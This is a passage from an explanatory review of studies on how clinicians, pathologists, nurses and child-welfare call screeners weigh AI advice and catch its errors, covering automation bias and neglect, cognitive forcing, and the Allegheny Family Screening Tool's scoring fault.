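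To identify it, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 80% to odds of 4. In the model, a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction ends up with

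log odds = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from her own reading)

The AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely its prediction is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. The weights b and d measure how much the radiologist relies on each source. Both equal 1 for an ideal reasoner, provided the AI's evidence includes only information she did not already have from her own reading.

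In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this pattern automation neglect because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the best-fitting model, radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Economists had already described a version of this mistake, called correlation neglect, in which people treat two related pieces of information as separate confirmations. For example, someone might read the same rumour in two newspapers and become twice as sure of it.

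A hypothetical patient shows why this leads to overconfidence. Suppose 20% of similar patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds of pneumonia rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

The AI's output also favours pneumonia by a factor of four. If that output depends entirely on the same shadow, it adds no new information, and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent, she multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%, which would be justified only if the output came from something she had missed.

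| Source of the AI's evidence | Correct probability | Treating it as independent, with full weight | Treating it as independent, with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shadow she has already seen | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| Equally strong evidence that she missed | 80% | 80% | 59% |

The last column uses Agarwal and colleagues' weights of 0.26 and 0.88. A radiologist with these weights ends up at 59% in both cases, which is 9 percentage points too high when the AI repeats what she knows and 21 points too low when it adds something. Telling her to trust the AI more would help when it adds something but would increase her error when it repeats what she knows.

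Ignoring the overlap can even make people revise in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some abnormality and the AI puts this patient's chance at 30%. Someone who knows nothing else should become more concerned. But a radiologist who has studied the image and settled on 50% may have reason to lower her estimate, since the AI gave the same image a lower probability than she did. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, whereas the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

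By their calculation, ignoring the overlap reversed the direction of the AI's evidence in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists 4.2 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In another quarter of assessments, where ignoring the overlap did not exaggerate the AI's evidence, it moved them 9.5 points closer. In the rest, it moved them 3.2 points further away, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

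The estimates of b and d depend on some strong assumptions, including that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis. The low weight on the AI could be partly sensible, because people should discount evidence that overlaps with what they already know. However, in a version of the model that removed the overlap, b was still only 0.53. The experiment also showed, independently of the model, that radiologists got worse when the AI was uncertain.

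Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, given how radiologists behave now, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment, it would be worth having them work with the AI on many more cases.

### How people can underweight advice and still follow it

Radiologists in the Dratsch study were swayed by wrong AI suggestions, while those in the Agarwal study gave the AI too little weight. These results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked at final answers when the advice was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight radiologists gave to all the advice, most of which was useful.

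Even a small weight on the AI's advice can change a radiologist's answer. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist studies one patient's scan and puts the chance of disease at 35%, while the AI's estimate is 95%. If the two estimates were independent, she should end up at about 91%. With the estimated weights she reaches only about 55%, but that is still above 50%, so she may report the disease. If the AI is wrong, she has made an error of commission even though she gave its advice only about a quarter of the weight she should have.

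This is most likely to happen when the radiologist is nearly undecided and the AI is very confident. Giving the AI's advice too little weight therefore partly protects her from wrong advice, but it also means she benefits less from right advice.

The two experiments also differed in ways that would affect how heavily people weighed the advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested category, after ten examples in which the system was always right. Eleven of them had only about five months' experience with mammograms. Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability, which conveys doubt. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, and the estimated weights varied from person to person.

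### A suggested number and ten seconds to decide

When an AI suggests a number, people can move part of the way towards it. Psychologists call a number's influence on a later estimate anchoring, even if the number is wrong or irrelevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied anchoring in 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit each.

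Overall, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases but replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, even though the AI made the estimates more accurate on average.

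Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 assessments, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. This rate is not comparable with the rate at which Dratsch's radiologists accepted wrong suggestions, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The AI may also not have caused all 38 switches. People often give a slightly different estimate when they see the same image again, and the experts did not do a second round without AI to measure how often this happens.

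In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Anchoring this strongly can be reasonable. The average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either, so two people who make such estimates should each move about halfway. But it would be a mistake to move as far towards bad advice as towards good. The experts moved less when the AI's estimate was poor, but they still moved towards it.

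The AI led experts to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times with the ten-second limit and 19 times without it. But the limit increased the weight experts gave the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48 and reduced the weight they gave their own estimates from 0.57 to 0.50. When experts switched to a wrong answer, they were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, though this difference is only suggestive because there were so few cases.

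A countdown only roughly imitates the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting. Still, relying more on advice when time is short can be sensible. The experts' unaided estimates were somewhat worse under time pressure, so it was reasonable to give the AI's estimates a little more weight.

### What experience changes

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced experts followed AI advice less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience, from under five years to over 15. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years' experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

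Following advice less often helps only if the advice people reject is mostly bad. Experience could make people better at noticing errors, or just more likely to reject advice whether or not it is correct.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-ray images, and in Britain some also report on them. The participants looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands, first without the AI, then with a map of the areas that had influenced it, and finally with its diagnosis and stated confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

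| Change in accuracy after all the AI's feedback | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The qualified radiographers lost less than half as much as the students from wrong advice and gained slightly more from right advice. This suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad, because ignoring the AI more often would have reduced the gain as well as the loss. They said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 19.3% of cases, compared with 32.7% for students.

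The evidence is weak, however. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, each participant saw only three examinations, and over 40% of participants used a mobile phone. Students were also less accurate to begin with, so they may have had more reason to change their minds.

Resisting wrong advice is also different from benefiting from AI overall. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither a radiologist's experience nor her unaided accuracy reliably predicted whether the AI would help her. In another study they cite, by Daniel Martin (2026), the radiologists who gained most had a more accurate idea of their own skill. For example, a radiologist who knows she is weak at spotting small fractures can rely on the AI for those and trust her own reading elsewhere.

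## Physicians with a failing AI: trust and judging first

People find it harder to judge their own skill when an AI often disagrees with them and nobody says who is right. Schlicker and colleagues put 48 people in that position in the heart-sound experiment mentioned earlier. Although they call the participants physicians, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. On average, participants rated their skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5.

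Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, a figure they took from published results for a real system. They had edited its recommendations by hand to produce the decline from 90% to zero. Participants could also see a graph of each sound, but in the last block the researchers showed the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

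| Average across participants | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' accuracy after seeing its advice | 81.45% | 58.33% |
| Confidence in their answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

On the trust scale, 3 means neutral. While the AI was giving only wrong answers, the average participant neither trusted nor distrusted it. Afterwards, only six people (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that it had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Even that figure may be too high, because asking about changes can suggest that there were some, and the study had no comparison group whose AI stayed the same.

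Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong, participants' accuracy there, 58%, is also their correction rate. Guessing at random would have scored about 50%, and anyone who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite each time.

No block met both standards of successful oversight. Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block and, as described earlier, worse than physicians without the AI in the other three. This fits a threshold of about 70–75% reliability, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* takes from Wickens and Dixon. Below that threshold, an aid may leave people worse off than having none. A hospital that compared its physicians only with the AI would have concluded that oversight improved as patients got worse diagnoses, because the physicians went from about 9 points below the AI to 58 points above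 it.

### Doubting oneself before the machine

Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence in their unaided answers was significantly lower by the third block. Trust in the AI was significantly lower only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned their own judgement before the AI's, perhaps because of the 96% figure.

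If so, they may have reasoned quite well from what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time unaided, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really were 96% accurate, it would be right in 89% of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. The table shows what she would see as the AI got worse, and what she would have to conclude about herself if she still believed the 96% figure.

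| AI's true accuracy | Disagreements in ten cases | Share of disagreements where the AI is right | Her own accuracy, if she still believes the 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% | 55% |
| 50% | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% | 23% |

Through the third block, the physician can explain every disagreement with the AI by assuming that she is more or less guessing. In the fourth, she would have to be much less accurate than a coin flip, so she has her first strong reason to suspect the AI. This would fit the late fall in trust. Ten cases are still weak evidence, though, because someone who was guessing would disagree with the AI on at least seven of them about one time in six.

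Researchers had linked self-confidence to reliance long before this. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators tended to work by hand when they were more confident in themselves than in the automation. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) argues that a person who accepts a wrong suggestion may have too little confidence in herself as well as too much trust in the AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) cites a finding by Chong and colleagues that people often blame themselves and "enter a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI".

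Still, the evidence that Schlicker's participants lost confidence in themselves first is weak. Over the whole experiment, confidence in final answers and trust fell by about the same amount (0.35 and 0.37 points). An early fall in confidence was easier to detect than an early fall in trust, because participants rated confidence ten times per block and trust only twice, and they differed from one another far more in trust. Everyone also saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness, or giving dozens of answers without learning whether they were right, could have lowered their confidence whatever the AI did.

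Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, avoided the problem of testing changes in accuracy in only one order. Their 80 participants, recruited online, judged whether an image contained more blue or orange squares, then saw an automated aid's answer and could change their own. Over six blocks of 50 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest.

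Neither trust nor self-confidence changed significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with them, participants whose aid was improving tended to switch to its answer more often over time, while those whose aid was deteriorating tended to switch less often. The difference between the groups was significant, although neither trend was significant by itself. Final accuracy clearly rose in the first group and fell in the second.

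People can follow good advice more without trusting it more, possibly because they don't have to notice how good the aid is overall. If a correct aid disagrees with someone on a question with two answers, her first answer must have been wrong. People often feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so she is readier to switch. With a better aid, more of the disagreements are of this kind, so people switch more often. Reliance can therefore look well calibrated in the data even if nobody has judged how accurate the aid is.

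Participants' self-confidence held steady in this experiment even when their aid was getting worse, whereas the physicians doubted themselves. But Holland and colleagues had told participants only that the aid was not always accurate. If the stated accuracy of 96% made the physicians doubt themselves, we would expect less self-doubt here. An experiment that varied only the stated accuracy could test this explanation.

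Holland and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. People may simply lose some trust in an imperfect machine as they use it. The drop in the physicians' trust from 3.40 to 3.03 is therefore poor evidence that they had noticed the AI's decline.

### Why judging first should help

Giving an answer before seeing the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the forms it takes there: checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to consider another hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis.

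The usual justification for forcing is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely examine each AI recommendation on its merits, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and apply it to every case. Forcing is supposed to interrupt this habit at the moment of decision. Judging first should also help because the person studies the evidence before the AI's answer can influence how she sees it, and can then easily tell when she and the AI disagree.

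Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. In one design, participants answered first and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants worked without AI or saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with the AI's stated confidence.

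| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers. But participants still followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% without forcing, and did much worse than people who had no AI.

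Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, because participants apparently also rejected more good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the result the same way. By the rough calculation in the table, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of pictures where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong on only 5% of pictures, the same gains and losses would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly 4 points.

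The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second delay. People also handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so companies may struggle to get staff to use these designs willingly.

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This is clear only for complete answers, which had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete answers rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the second rise could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

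### Why it did not help the physicians

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who judged first to override more of the AI's errors. In the last block, these participants got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation before listening. Based on the reported spread of scores, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the difference alone could be due to chance. However, the two groups' patterns over the four blocks did differ significantly. The experiment provides no evidence that judging first helped, but it is too small to show that judging first did harm.

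In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were two possible answers, so a participant could lose accuracy only by abandoning a right first answer. Those who judged first ended up below their own unaided accuracy, so they must have switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They had listened to the heart, formed a view and seen that the AI gave a different answer, but they lacked a reason to trust their own judgment over a system with a stated accuracy of 96%. Cognitive forcing addresses inattention but gives people no new information about which answer is right.

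Judging first may even have worsened their self-doubt, because each disagreement then directly contradicted an answer they had just given. This is a guess, since the participants who saw the recommendation first gave no unaided answers, and nobody knows how their private opinions changed.

The role of the mismatched graphs is also unclear. Participants who judged first saw the same mismatched material when they gave their unaided answers, and their accuracy held up, so the mismatch can't have ruined their ability to diagnose. But it may have made participants less sure and more willing to accept the AI's advice. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of an AI that was wrong every time. They also cannot rule out order effects, because the worst advice always came last, when participants were most tired and had already seen the AI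 do well. They expect real malfunctions to be subtler or more variable than a decline to zero accuracy within 40 cases.

Experienced specialists have reacted to judging first in almost the opposite way. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment along with the image, and eight had to record their own first. After seeing the AI's assessment, those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed.

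This stubbornness brought little benefit, because the AI was right about 94% of the time. Radiologists who judged first were 90% accurate, and those who saw the AI's assessment immediately were 91% accurate. On the findings that experts dispute least, those who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they are in the same directions as in the meal experiment. The radiologists who judged first were also less inclined to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so judging first may discourage a second look in the cases that need one most.

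Experience might explain the contrast. The veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years in the job, while nearly half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience. People who are sure of their first answer may keep it whatever the AI says, while people who are unsure may drop it whenever the AI disagrees. Answering first helps only if the person can tell which disagreements to take seriously. However, Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect their results, although with only 11 experienced doctors they could have missed an effect.

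Other evidence on forcing in clinical decisions is also discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in a study of 373 people, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Recording physicians' first answers could still help a hospital notice that an AI is failing. In the hypothetical example above, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60% raised disagreements from 3 in 10 cases to 4.5 in 10, a change one physician would hardly notice. Over 1,000 cases, however, disagreements would rise from about 300 to about 450, far more than chance could produce. That rise would alert the hospital, which would then have to find out whether the AI or the physicians had changed. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, are better placed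 to detect malfunctions than a physician treating patients under time pressure. They add that judging first may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

An AI can mislead people even if it works well on most patients and badly on only a few. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) summarise their own experiment on this problem, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did so without AI, with an AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

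The researchers report that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Better performance meant showing more concern for patients heading for an emergency and less for those who were not. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants worried more about the stable patients than about the ones in danger. This fits Morey and colleagues' report that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Adding the AI's notes to its predictions made no significant difference.

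Both figures describe extremes, so although the losses look much bigger than the gains, the average effect would depend on how often the AI is that right or that wrong. The cases also differed. The AI struggled with some patients whom nurses assessed easily on their own, so a misleading prediction could make the nurses' performance on those patients much worse.

This differs from the physicians' inability to notice a general decline, because a nurse who knew the AI's average accuracy still would not have known which predictions were wrong. Morey and colleagues think that their participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. They suggest that the prediction changed how nurses thought about the patient, rather than that nurses made too little effort or consciously left the judgement to the AI. If they are right, telling nurses to try harder would do little good. Having them assess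 the patient before seeing the prediction would address its influence on their thinking, provided they then kept their assessment when it was sound.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether an AI aid is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when an AI aid suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right.

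## Child-welfare call screeners: catching errors with outside information

Schlicker's physicians had only a heart recording, a graph and the AI's answer to help them tell which was wrong. Staff at a child-welfare hotline have more information, because they know what the caller reported and can look up the family's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what such staff did when a software fault gave them wrong risk scores. The fault created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have set up themselves, since a missed case can leave a child in danger.

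When someone reports suspected neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records of earlier welfare cases, arrests, public benefits and behavioural health. The first version estimated two probabilities for each child: that the child would enter foster care if the county investigated, and that someone would report the child again if it didn't. The tool turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, it also displayed a "mandatory" flag, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

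### Scores that should have been different

The tool queried the county's database while the screener waited, and the database sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a parent with several earlier welfare cases as if they had none. The researchers later obtained the score the tool should have shown for each family and compared it with the one the screener had seen. In a second paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) give the counts for 10,946 reports in which screeners had a choice.

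| Displayed score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Exactly right | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Nearly all the errors were missing flags. By the same counts, the tool failed to display 1,958 of the 2,849 flags it should have displayed (69%) and displayed only 41 that it shouldn't have.

"Right" here means the score the tool would have calculated without the fault, which may differ from the real danger to the child. The recalculated scores also include some changes made after the call, such as changes to who is named in the records as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised a family's recalculated score, the original score would look too low partly because the screener had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

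### What the screeners did

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low and about 30% otherwise. The two rates would have been equal if screeners had simply followed the display. If choosing to investigate counts as spotting that the risk was higher than displayed, the screeners' d′ was about 0.8, which is well above zero but about half that of the reviewer in the earlier worked example.

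The best evidence comes from families the tool should have flagged. Screeners investigated these families about equally often whatever score the tool displayed, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations suggest that these decisions were sensible. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the investigators did not know the scores, so the tool could not have influenced them directly.

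Screeners did less well with flags that should not have been there. They investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those with a wrong flag. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags but also about a third of the right ones, which means they barely distinguished between the two (d′ of about 0.2). Because there were only around 41 wrong flags, the 57% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference between 57% and 66% could easily be due to chance.

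The 2022 paper is more cautious about these flags than the first one. Fogliato and colleagues compared wrongly flagged families with similar unflagged families and found that screeners tended to investigate the flagged ones more often. Those investigations led to services or a reopened case less often. They describe this as a "slight tendency" towards automation bias, though this is also uncertain because the numbers are small.

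Screeners therefore avoided errors of omission better than errors of commission. Skitka's students had nothing to prompt them to check when their aid missed something, but screeners have to make a decision on every hotline call, whatever the tool displays. The rules also made it harder to override a wrong flag than to correct a missing one. Supervisors reviewed every recommendation, but screeners needed a supervisor's explicit approval to skip an investigation only when the tool had flagged the family.

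### What they could check the score against

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. They also had access to the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had received zeros. They had time to read those records, and many had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. They were also free to depart from the score. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so they don't know how much each one contributed.

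The order of work may also have helped. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners assessed each family and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. A supervisor then saw the score and made the final decision. Judging first didn't help Schlicker's physicians, but a screener who disagreed with the score could go back to the file.

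Signal detection theory explains why the call and the records matter. Suppose the tool shows a score of 12 for two families, but one of them should have had an 18. A screener who sees only the scores can only guess which one is wrong, so among families with a 12, her d′ (her ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones) is zero. To do better, she needs information that differs between the two families and does not contain the same error.

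Outside information can come from a source that overlaps with the tool's. The screeners read largely the same records the tool was supposed to use, but the fault had not affected what they saw. If the records had been wrong, the screeners could have discovered the problem only from the call.

Some errors are visible in the output alone. Fogliato and colleagues mention that the tool displayed a score of 0 for newborns during its first four months. Anyone who knew that the scale starts at 1 could tell that a 0 was wrong without opening a file, but they couldn't detect a false 12 this way.

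### Correcting the score or ignoring it

A screener who never looked at the score could have produced much the same results. She would have read the records and investigated families with worrying histories, and so would have seemed to correct every score that was too low. The most serious rival explanation is therefore that screeners generally ignored the tool.

Screeners' decisions changed when the tool arrived, which suggests they were not ignoring it completely. Fogliato and colleagues report that the share of families investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those who qualified for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. The researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first part of 2016, and they knew of no policy change that could explain the later one.

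Most families who qualified for a flag never had it displayed, so the flag can't be the whole reason. Their displayed scores were usually still fairly high, which may have been enough. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family histories in general.

Screeners may also have used some scores and ignored others. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores but paid attention to very high or low ones. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, though they did not object to such tools in principle. If Allegheny's screeners behaved the same way, the 60% and 30% for displayed scores of 11 to 15 may mean that they ignored those scores and relied on the file.

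The result is the same for the family, but the difference matters for predicting what screeners will do with other tools, because people who ignore a score don't benefit when it is right.

Many of the errors were also small, and Fogliato and colleagues note that only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. If a family's score should have been 14 and the tool displayed 13, the screener had almost nothing to correct, so her decision is weak evidence of her ability to resist errors. The best evidence against this objection comes from scores that were more than 12 points too low, but those cases are a small part of the data.

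The fault also wasn't random, because false zeros could lower the count only for families that had something in their records. Such families may have been in more danger than the recalculated score indicated, and the 2022 analysis supports this. Among families with the same recalculated score, those whose displayed score had been too low had about 70% higher odds of being investigated. Once investigated, they also had nearly three times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. This second figure may partly reflect how the outcome was defined, because only a family with an old case can have it reopened.

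There is good evidence that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence about how often they recognised that a particular score was wrong.

### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues found that the same workers' decisions had a smaller racial disparity than the tool's recommendations. They compared the real decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool scored at 15 or more. That policy would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the real decisions was 9 points.

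The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
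| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The second analysis still supported the main finding, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. The tool alone was more accurate than the workers in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) and less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

The tool alone would have investigated more children, which could explain part of the difference in the gaps. Fogliato and colleagues accounted for this by having the hypothetical tool investigate as many families as the workers did. The gap between reports involving Black children and other reports was then 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for the workers. The researchers found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one group than for the other. The workers were using other information, and their gap was about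 as large as before the tool existed.

Workers told Cheng and colleagues in interviews that they considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who consulted criminal and medical records only for evidence that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that somebody's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Caseworkers in Wildeman's study likewise objected that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context.

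The old prison record was accurate, and the tool was using it as designed, to predict events up to two years ahead. This worker was asking whether the child needed help now, which is different from correcting a false zero. A smaller racial gap therefore does not by itself show that there were fewer errors, especially since nobody knows how much danger the uninvestigated children were in.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dispute the relevance of the comparison, calling it "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019, and concluded that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11 points. Two of the three researchers were on the team that developed the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family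 Screening Tool*. Fogliato and colleagues had found no such reduction, but their data ended in 2017, so it didn't cover later versions of the tool.

These claims are mostly about different comparisons. Workers using the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone would have had, and their gap may also have been smaller than it would have been without the tool.

The county has since fixed the fault, replaced the first version in late 2018 and updated the tool again in 2019. The tool now predicts only whether a court will remove the child from the home within two years. For families with a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under, screeners now see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number, and they still need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They see a similar low-risk notice for some low-scoring families without young children. The county still uses the tool and describes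 it as supporting professional judgement. When screeners see a notice, they have even less of the tool's output than before, so they depend more on the call and the records to find an error.

### Information or expertise

Many of the Allegheny screeners had better information than the tool and also had experience working without it, so the fault alone cannot show which protected them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined how child-abuse hotline workers' experience relates to their agreement with risk scores. But agreement includes accepting both right and wrong scores, so it can't show by itself whether experience protects workers from the tool's errors.

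An experiment could separate the two by giving experienced and new screeners scores for the same past reports, with errors planted in some of the scores. Half of each group would see only the scores, and the other half would also see the call notes and records. Even experienced screeners should be unable to tell wrong scores from right ones if the scores are plausible and they see nothing else. If expertise matters because it helps people use outside information, experienced screeners should do better than new ones only when they have the notes and records.

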